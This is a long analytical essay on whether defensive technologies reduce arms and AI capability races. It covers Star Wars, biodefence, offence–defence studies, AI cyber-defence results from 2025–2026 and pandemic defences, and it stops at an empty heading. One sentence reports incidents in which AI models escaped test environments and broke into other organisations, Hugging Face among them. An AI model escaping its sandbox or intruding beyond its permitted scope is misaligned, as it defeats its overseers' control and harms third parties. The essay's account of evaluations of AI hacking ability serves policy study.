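In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to explore defences against Soviet missiles, including space-based defences. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry.

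The Soviet Union first responded to SDI by imitating it. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, but did not commit to deploying anything. Most of the projects already existed, and the defence industry used SDI to get support for them. By 1987 planners were considering cheaper countermeasures, including decoys, missiles that climbed faster or rotated to spread the heat from a laser, and weapons against American satellites. One design gave a single large missile eight second stages, so that a defence would face many targets early in the flight.

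Hardly any of these countermeasures entered service, but they affected the negotiations. Podvig found that Soviet leaders became willing to reduce their missiles without first getting limits on SDI, partly because they were confident that they could defeat it if necessary. On the whole, he concluded, SDI made arms control harder and encouraged new missile projects. One adviser's papers can't show every motive, but they are better evidence than the memoirs and speeches that historians had relied on.

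Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. At their 1986 summit in Reykjavik, Mikhail Gorbachev answered that the United States wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. Anyone who hopes to calm an AI race by promising rivals access to the best defensive models would face the same doubt.

Bill Clinton put off a decision on a national missile defence in September 2000. Most countries, including many American allies, had warned that it would start an arms race (Brookings, 2016). George W. Bush went ahead with the defence and withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Warhead numbers did not rise sharply. In May 2002, Russia and the United States had agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and a 2010 treaty lowered the limit to 1,550.

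Competition moved to new kinds of weapon instead. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several that could get around missile defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle called Avangard and a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon (unrelated to the older American missile of that name). The essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) says that Russian worries about American missile defence and the end of the treaty appear to have contributed to the torpedo's development. Avangard seems to descend from a 1987 Soviet project, which Podvig traces through flight tests in 1990 and 2004. If so, American plans for a space-based missile shield, which was never built, helped to produce a weapon three decades later.

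Russia's stated reason may still have been partly an excuse. *The Missile Defense “Arms Race” Myth*, which disputes that missile defence causes arms races, counted 44 American ground-based interceptors, with 64 planned by 2030. These could stop only a small part of a full Russian attack. But Russian planners also had to consider what the system might become, much as McNamara had planned for a Soviet defence that never arrived.

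Quackenbush and Drury (2011), in *National Missile Defense and (dis) Satisfaction*, tested whether American missile defence made other states less content with the international order. They used records of how states behaved towards each other from 1985 to 2004 and United Nations votes from 1985 to 2008. According to a research digest by Carpenter and Grufman (2011), *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, they found "no support at all" for the usual arguments that it did. This is a useful check on diplomats' warnings, but a country can develop a new torpedo without changing how it votes at the United Nations, and the data end ten years before Putin's announcement.

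### Shelters and evacuation

American planners treated fallout shelters as part of the same package as missile defence, even though shelters can't hurt anyone in another country. McNamara explained that an attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the defended cities and let the wind carry the fallout in, so he included an expanded shelter programme, at about $800 million, in the cost of defending cities. A Soviet planner who worried about American interceptors would have had some reason to worry about the shelters too.

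Americans worried about Soviet civil defence. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, warned that it could help the Soviet Union survive a nuclear war and so win a crisis. But a CIA study two years later concluded that Soviet leaders couldn't be confident of how well their civil defences would work, and that these defences were unlikely to make them take greater risks.

Evacuation was harder to interpret than shelters because of its timing. Emptying cities takes days, and everybody can see it. A government might do it because it feared an attack or because it was about to launch one and expected retaliation. The other side would have to judge which was true while its own cities were still full. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion programme that relied heavily on moving people out of cities in a crisis. Many local governments refused to take part,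 and Congress never funded the full plan.

Civil defence gave hawks on both sides an argument, but it is hard to name a weapon that either country built because of the other's shelters. One explanation is that neither side believed the shelters would work well enough. Switzerland built shelter places for nearly its whole population, but it had no nuclear weapons, so nobody could mistake its shelters for preparation to strike first. Backup power, stored food and offline hospital records might likewise look harmless in a country that cannot attack anyone, and slightly less harmless in one that can.

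### Biodefence after the ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but allows work with germs for protective purposes, and it has no system of inspections. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

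Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were hiding a biological weapons programme of their own. This was plausible because real biodefence uses much of what a weapons programme does, including dangerous germs, aerosol chambers and vaccines. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues that being able to tell defence from offence doesn't solve the security dilemma. The Soviet programme illustrates one reason it might not, since an aggressor can hide weapons development behind work that looks defensive.

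In September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy and used it to make a harmless substitute for anthrax. Jefferson included a plan to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had altered, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. American officials described all three as defensive, and each had a plausible protective purpose. But the United States hadn't declared them in its yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. An inspector who found a foreign government testing germ bomblets would probably not have accepted that the work was defensive.

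The disclosures had little visible effect on their own, because the anthrax letters that killed five Americans began arriving within weeks. American biodefence spending rose from less than $1 billion a year to several billion. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. No public evidence shows that these projects led another state to start building weapons, but Russia has since repeatedly accused American-funded laboratories abroad of weapons work.

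Biodefence therefore caused the most alarm when researchers built a threat in order to study it, and less when they worked on vaccines or disease surveillance. An AI company that trains a model to attack computer networks to test defences would have much the same difficulty as the builders of Clear Vision in convincing a rival government that its work is defensive.

### Statistical tests

Political scientists have also looked for patterns across many wars. Their results disagree.

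| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | European wars since 1648 | Mixed, and wars were less frequent when military technology favoured offence |
| Adams | Great powers and nuclear states, 1800–1997 | The balance helps to predict both attack and conquest |
| Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney | Wars and lesser military disputes across the international system | Doubtful that the balance matters much |

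Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, modelled how the number of wars and disputes in each period relates to shifts in the offence–defence balance. Their results cast doubt on offence–defence theory, while other theories of international relations had important explanatory power. Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, found support for the theory among a narrower group of powerful states. She treated deterrence as a separate condition alongside offence and defence, which may suit the nuclear age better than a simple scale from offence to defence.

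Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found some support for the theory that war is less likely when defence has the advantage. The major powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons, and states with a common border have fought much more often than distant ones. But Europe had more wars between 1648 and 1789, when defence seemed to have the advantage, than in the century before 1914, when it seemed to have lost it. Fearon argues that strong defences made war safer for rulers, who could fight over a border province without much risk of losing the capital, whereas a ruler who started a war when armies could win decisively might lose everything.

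Part of the disagreement is over how to measure the offence-defence balance. Fearon treated long wars of attrition as a sign of strong defence and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offence. An earlier study by Stephen Van Evera had supported the theory, but it counted defensive alliances as part of the balance. Fearon objected that this comes close to saying that peace is more likely when states try to avoid war.

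He also warned against confusing the offence–defence balance with the balance of power. A country that learns to use tanks before its neighbours do may win easily, though they might have stopped it if they had used tanks equally well. An early lead in AI could be dangerous for the same reason, even if AI favours defenders once everyone has it. These studies counted wars and disputes but did not measure how quickly states developed new technology, so even a clear result would provide little evidence on whether better defences slow a capability race.

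### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Peace between the superpowers rested on each side's ability to retaliate. Most protection against disease or software flaws leaves that ability intact. If China vaccinates its population against a new virus, American missiles work as well as before, and the United States would probably benefit because fewer infected travellers would arrive from China. Shared software repairs can also help both sides, whereas a missile interceptor in North Dakota does not protect Russia.

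An AI defence would resemble missile defence if it stopped a rival from retaliating against an attack. AI that guided interceptors or found hidden submarines would clearly do this, but protection against cyberattack would do so only if the rival relied on cyberattacks to retaliate. A practical test, suggested by Laird's worry about Sentinel, is whether the system would be most useful if its owner struck first. Air filters and backup records would help about equally whoever started the war, while a system that could stop only a few surviving missiles would be far more useful to the side that struck first.

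Fearon later argued in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even AGI is unlikely to end nuclear vulnerability. AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed a rival's entire arsenal or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps going right at the same moment, and it could not be realistically tested. The target could add decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command systems off outside networks. If missile defence became almost perfect, rivals could try to deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them or using undersea drones.

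Fearon concludes that getting to AGI first wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons already limit what the country leading in AI could do to some of its rivals. That should lower the stakes of the race between the United States and China, but the two countries still compete hard. Either their leaders don't share Fearon's confidence, or they are racing over things that nuclear weapons can't protect, such as markets, technological leadership and influence over smaller states.

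Fearon bases his argument on the limits of prediction and engineering rather than on tests of AI systems, and he accepts that small improvements could cause trouble. If AI made existing nuclear forces easier to find, their owners would probably build more or different ones, with the costs and dangers of an arms race. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor to the collection, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Karl Mueller of RAND shares Mazarr's concern that such a belief could be dangerous even if false.

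Fearon worries more about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons and small groups using it to destroy public trust. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in keeping such tools from these groups, although the technology has so many peaceful uses that controlling it would be very hard. Defences against these groups are the least like missile defence, since neither government relies on terrorists to deter the other.

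## Cyber defence with AI, as observed in 2025 and 2026

Cybersecurity is the most direct test of whether good defences make a lead in AI less useful, because the newest models have already attacked simulated networks and searched real software for flaws. Their skills have grown quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models went from 27 per cent on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 to 76 per cent that November. The stakes of a race depend on whether defenders have used these skills fast enough that owning the best model gives a country or company little power over others.

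### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Before a software flaw stops being dangerous, someone has to find it, check that an attacker could use it, and report it privately to the software's makers. The makers then have to write a fix, called a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the patch. OpenAI said in an announcement, which the trade magazine Pipeline republished, that a report of a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a fix is running.

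AI most speeds up the early steps of finding and fixing software flaws. A model can read far more code than a person can, test a suspected flaw on an isolated copy of the program and draft a patch. It can also filter out false alarms, which take up a lot of time for the small teams behind much open-source software. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, run with the security company Trail of Bits, experts check the models' findings and maintainers decide which patches to accept.

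Installing patches is much harder to speed up. A hospital can't restart its monitors whenever a patch arrives, and a water company may depend on equipment whose manufacturer has closed. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Siemens Energy, which sells equipment and services to utilities, warned in POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026) that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover.

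Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a flaw and writing a patch takes 30 days, and installing the patch everywhere takes another 60. AI that cuts the first part to two days shortens the total from 90 days to 62. But if attackers used to need 30 days after the patch's release to exploit the flaw and now need one, they have 59 days to break in instead of 30.

### What defenders have found and fixed

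Some of the clearest measurements come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams entered automated systems to find and patch them without human help. Together the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, and a patch took about 45 minutes. The competition did not require anyone to install the patches on working infrastructure, such as a power station.

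Developers have published less about their own programmes. OpenAI credited its tools with helping to fix more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws, according to the summary *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, but gave no figures on repair times. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Maintainers had had little time to fix them, so the figure mostly reflects the size of the backlog rather than how much of it they would eventually clear.

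OpenAI also searched its own systems with its latest cyber models. More than 250 people took part, treating the work with the urgency of a live attack. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts five weeks of repairs but warns that a repair marked complete has not necessarily been independently verified. If a company that builds frontier models needed hundreds of people for this work, a town council will find it difficult.

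All these programmes count the flaws they fix, but attackers exploit the ones that remain. Simulated attacks give a better idea of whether those are enough to break into a system.

### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its design. It followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

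| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

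*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

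Unlike most real networks, this one was small and didn't use cloud services, but it also had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that make many companies easier to attack. AISI thought that a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might have improved the models' results.

The absence of anyone responding to alarms could matter a great deal, because an alert security team has plenty of time to notice an intruder that needs 15 hours. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of the exercises on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

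Detecting an attack doesn't always stop it, though. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which human testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time. Staff at one organisation disconnected infected machines within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers still took over the main Windows network at both and reached the systems each had named as its most sensitive.

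### How partial defences can raise the value of a lead

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt against the Zero Energy network, while its successor, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in every completed attempt.

A lead mattered less against a weaker network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July it took over a weakly defended network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The lead therefore added five or six successes in ten, compared with ten in ten against the hardened network. These tests compared different pairs of models, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the pattern makes sense because hardening a network to the level of Zero Energy keeps out models that are slightly behind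 while still letting in the best one.

This is a problem for the argument that defensive AI lowers the stakes of capability races. Defences reduce the advantage of leading only if they also stop attacks that use the newest model. If they stop everyone except the leader, they make leading more valuable, much as Stafford and colleagues' model would predict. Such defences can still be well worth having, because far more attackers use ordinary models than the best one, but they may do little to reassure a government that fears the leader.

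The leader's advantage has been brief so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to matching Mythos Preview on the weakly defended network, succeeding in two of ten attempts compared with Mythos's three, according to gentic.news. Kimi K3 succeeded once, about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. A rival who is confident of catching up that quickly has less reason to panic about being second. But three months might be long enough to break into many important systems, and intruders can leave hidden ways to return.

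While it lasts, this advantage belongs to those who can run the model without safeguards, namely the developer, any government it supplies and anyone who steals a copy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is why the company strengthened its protections before release.

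### The defender's window

OpenAI uses the term "defender's window" for the time before attackers catch up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, used it in his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that earlier that year OpenAI had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described the window as a brief period in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

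OpenAI says defenders are ahead because they can let AI read their own code directly and can use frontier models while attackers rely on open ones. It illustrates this temporary lead with a chart that it labels as neither a measurement nor a forecast. OpenAI sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

The claim is plausible for criminals, most of whom can't train a frontier model, but weaker for a rival state that has its own or can steal one. The window therefore does little to ease governments' fear of one another.

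The window matters for the speed of AI development because defenders must use today's best model to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes before widely available models match it. If widely available models catch up in four months and defenders need six, attackers have two months to use flaws that defenders haven't yet fixed.

Defenders could close that gap by working faster. A leading developer might also try to lengthen *L* by pushing further ahead, but that would intensify the race, and it would fail if its followers sped up too. If every developer worked at half speed, the same lead in capability would last eight months instead of four, and defenders would finish with two months to spare. The window is a reason for developers to slow down together, but also a reason for a developer to stay ahead if it doesn't trust others to slow down. OpenAI's October proposals include equipping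 defenders and pacing development at the frontier.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, more than 100 companies and other organisations warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated in the coming months. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) took this to mean that organisations had only months to prepare. Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, connected the letter to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations. In one, OpenAI's models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that signed the letter.

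According to TechInformed, the signers also included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and major banks. Many of them would profit if others took their advice. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to expand programmes that give trusted defenders access to cyber-capable AI, which AI developers and security companies sell. Banks are likely targets and would benefit from better protection that others pay for.

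That doesn't make the warning wrong, and the December results from AISI, which has no model to sell, support it. In the letter, the signers also asked AI developers to provide significant funding, and much of their advice concerned old problems such as weak passwords and unpatched software. But they didn't ask developers to build more powerful models more slowly, which would have given defenders more time. They suggested judging progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work, which would be much more useful than counting the flaws found.

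### Why weak defenders stay exposed

Some organisations wouldn't benefit much from a longer window because they aren't using the one they have. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. In a British government survey the paper cites, 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

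Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has often been a sensible gamble. Vulnerable organisations have outnumbered skilled attackers, and a criminal who has to do the work by hand will choose the most profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one in five chance of bringing in $10,000. The attack is worth $2,000 on average, so a criminal won't attempt it if the labour costs $5,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the firm becomes a target even though its defences haven't changed.

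They expect such firms to invest more eventually, but probably only after suffering serious damage. A firm rarely pays for all the harm a break-in does to its customers, so even a well-informed manager may spend too little. Copying today's best defenders wouldn't be enough, because AI lets attackers exploit new flaws sooner. These firms would have to patch flaws faster than the leaders do now.

Almost any attacker can threaten organisations that lag behind in cyber defence. A hostile government doesn't need the best AI to break into a water company that still uses default passwords. Fixing those passwords would protect the public from many attackers, but it would do little to reduce the advantage of having the best model in a capability race.

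### When defensive spending outpaces offensive spending

*The Adversarial Discount* presents a model in which a defender's early advantage can shrink. It measures that advantage with a ratio *R*, which is the increase in the chance of a break-in from one more unit of offensive AI, divided by the reduction from one more unit of defensive AI. Defence has the better return when *R* is below 1.

If the attacker has not yet invested in AI, and one assumes that its efforts to get round defences bring diminishing returns in a standard way, the paper's formula reduces to

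*R* = *R*₀ + (*α* + *β*) × *d*.

Here *R*₀ is the ratio before anyone invests, *d* is the amount of defensive AI, *α* measures how much AI strengthens attacks, and *β* measures how quickly attackers learn to get round defences. With *R*₀ = 0.4, *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.7 after one unit of defence and reaches 1 after two. Beyond that point, more defence would still make break-ins less likely, but an extra unit of attack would change the odds more than an extra unit of defence. Defenders can use AI to search for their own flaws before attackers do, but they then have to make repairs without interrupting their services, a constraint attackers don't face.

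The larger problem for defenders is having many systems to protect. If defensive effort spread over ten systems is only a tenth as effective on each, *R*₀ rises from 0.4 to 4. But if signs of an attack on one system help to detect attacks on all the others, the number of systems makes no difference. Sharing those signs can therefore matter more than buying better AI.

A company can share warnings among its own systems, but it can't see attacks on its competitors. The paper argues that companies will therefore spend too much on private protection, which partly sends attackers to somebody else, and too little on pooling what they know. This conclusion rests on economic reasoning outside the paper's formal model. If it is right, some of the best investments in cyber defence don't require a frontier model and so shouldn't add to the race. Rival governments would find it harder to pool warnings,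 because that would reveal which intrusions each of them can detect.

### Who got the models and who didn't

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations, through Project Glasswing, and provided $100 million to support its use. The first partners were mostly large American companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI offered broader access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, checked applicants' identities and grew to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations to take part, including open-source security teams and large businesses. The Next Web described a market splitting between developers who thought these models too dangerous for wide use and those who thought defenders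 would be outmatched without broad access to them.

In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Until then many defenders had found that frontier models often refused to help them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). TechInformed reported that hospitals, schools and water companies often lack the staff to operate the models, so OpenAI planned to reach them through outside security providers. This makes those providers more attractive targets, because an attacker who breaks into one could reach many of its customers.

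OpenAI later promised $1 billion of subsidised access for defenders with small budgets, starting in the United States. A hospital in Kenya or Peru may need the help at least as much, but would have to wait.

Governments have also decided who gets access. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order was reportedly a response to the kind of hacking ability that Mythos Preview had shown, but it also took the models away from defenders.

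### Do the excluded join the race?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that other countries now know they can lose that access within days. This gives them a reason to build their own. OpenAI had written in April that democratic societies should turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors caught up. A government outside that group, or unsure of staying in it, could easily conclude that it needs a lead too.

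Few countries excluded from frontier models could build their own. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that most countries instead negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and improve basic security. Excluded countries therefore seem more likely to use open-weight models than to become new competitors at the frontier.

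China is the obvious exception because it can build its own models, but it was already doing so before the American order. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in the month after the order, much too soon for the order to have been the reason. Losing access might still persuade Chinese leaders to spend more, though nothing in the published record of 2026 shows this happening.

### When older models are good enough

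Defence also feeds the race less when defenders can do without the best model, as they often can for routine work. Brockman asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then spent about an hour fixing them. The site was simple and Brockman was advertising his company's product, but most small organisations have equally ordinary problems. The signers of the August letter recommended capable, cheaper models for broad coverage and frontier models for the hardest problems.

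Attackers don't always need the best models either, as OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, acknowledged in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an AI coding agent against about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but succeeded in only a few cases. Woodward and Rogoyski found that such campaigns had relied on familiar weaknesses, including unpatched software and default passwords. They concluded that AI did not yet create ways into systems with sound basic security. The Zero Energy result weakens that conclusion, at least for unmonitored networks.

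Open models still trail closed ones by a wide margin on harder problems. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. Attacking a flaw isn't the same task as finding and fixing one, but defenders who know which flaws are exploitable can fix those first.

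The makers of browsers, operating systems and other software that nearly everyone uses therefore probably need frontier models the most. There are few of them, and a hospital outside the access programmes could install their patches without using the models.

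## Biological and informational defences in practice

Defences against disease and manipulation usually take longer to build than software defences. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but defences against disease depend on buildings, factories and habits, and defences against manipulation depend on what people believe. They are also harder to test, since researchers can't release a dangerous virus to see whether a city copes. The evidence comes from ordinary outbreaks, trials of defences against infections such as Covid-19, and experiments in which volunteers argue with chatbots.

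### Finding an outbreak early

Doctors usually notice a new disease only after several patients fall ill in the same unusual way. Testing sewage and travellers can reveal one sooner. Researchers in San Diego found new Covid-19 variants in sewage up to 14 days before they appeared in samples from patients. An American programme that tested volunteers at four airports found one Omicron variant a week before any other US laboratory reported it, and another 43 days before. If infections double every three and a half days, acting 14 days earlier means acting when there are only a sixteenth as many infections.

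Most of this testing looks for known viruses. As Vitalik Buterin points out, the usual PCR test copies a genetic sequence that someone has to choose in advance, so it can't find a virus nobody has seen before. Metagenomic sequencing can, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, but it costs more, and a new virus makes up a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage.

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on protecting the United States from biological threats, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) call for metagenomic sequencing in a nationwide monitoring system. They want legal standards for the system's coverage and speed, and a trust fund to pay for it. The sewage-testing network that the United States started in 2020 had more than 1,000 sites about two years later, so a wider system could probably be running within a few years if Congress paid for it.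 But early warning only helps if someone acts on it, and that depends on the other defences.

### Cleaner air

Air cleaning works very well in controlled conditions. In 2022 British and American researchers reported that five far-UVC lamps removed 98 per cent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that seems to be safer for skin and eyes than the light from older germ-killing lamps. In an earlier experiment in Lima, guinea pigs breathed the air from a tuberculosis ward for more than a year. Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling cut the share that caught the disease from 35 to 9.5 per cent.

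Results in ordinary buildings are weaker, partly because people also catch infections elsewhere. An Australian trial put ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four aged-care homes for about two years. The main analysis found no clear fall in respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis found 12 per cent fewer infections. In the US state of Georgia, primary schools that had improved both ventilation and filtration reported 48 per cent fewer Covid-19 cases over four weeks in late 2020 than schools that had done neither. But the schools chose whether to make these changes, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways.

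Ultraviolet lamps in classrooms had run into the same difficulty in the 1940s. They seemed to reduce the spread of measles in schools near Philadelphia, but a later trial in rural New York found little overall benefit, perhaps because the pupils also rode to school together on buses without lamps.

Few buildings have ventilation designed to stop infection. The American society of heating and ventilation engineers published a standard for such ventilation in 2023, but it is voluntary. Portable filters could reach many classrooms and clinics within months. Rebuilding ventilation systems would take much longer. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 36,000 American schools needed to repair or replace their systems just to meet ordinary needs.

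### Masks and respirators

In a trial covering 600 villages in Bangladesh with about 340,000 adults, researchers promoted masks in about half of the villages. In those villages, 42 per cent of people wore masks, compared with 13 per cent in the others, and the rate of confirmed Covid-19 with symptoms was 9 per cent lower. In a Norwegian trial, researchers asked half of about 4,600 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. In that group, 8.9 per cent reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 per cent of the others, though people who know they are wearing a mask may report symptoms differently.

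These trials tested advice to wear simple masks, so they are weak evidence about well-fitted respirators, which can remove more than 90 per cent of the particles a wearer would otherwise breathe in. Reusable ones last for years. At $20 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion. Governments have rarely prepared on this scale. The American national stockpile had about 12 million disposable N95 respirators in early 2020, when officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still list quick supply of protective equipment among the capacities that need investment.

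### Vaccines

Vaccines have the strongest evidence but arrive late. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain began vaccinating the public in December. One modelling study estimated that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in the following year. Designing the first candidate took days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly wouldn't by itself shorten the wait much.

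The 100 Days Mission, an international effort, aims to cut the time from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready to about three months. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, permanent contracts for hospitals to run emergency trials, and reserve manufacturing capacity modelled on an American scheme that lets the military call on commercial airliners. But in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public first in 2020.

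### Screening DNA orders

Many DNA suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily, with uneven results. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

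On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, which Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan describe in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that a government institute has verified. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that such software hasn't approved. But the policy applies only to buyers with federal research money and doesn't take full effect until October 2027. Severance and Jordan want Congress to pass a law covering everyone else early in the term that begins in January 2027. They want binding rules within a year of the law passing, which would mean by about early 2028.

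Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for screening than for clean air. Putting filters in 80 per cent of classrooms makes the pupils in them safer, but if 80 per cent of suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Foreign suppliers matter for the same reason. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that they might adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers, which could spread screening faster than a treaty would.

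### Buterin's estimate

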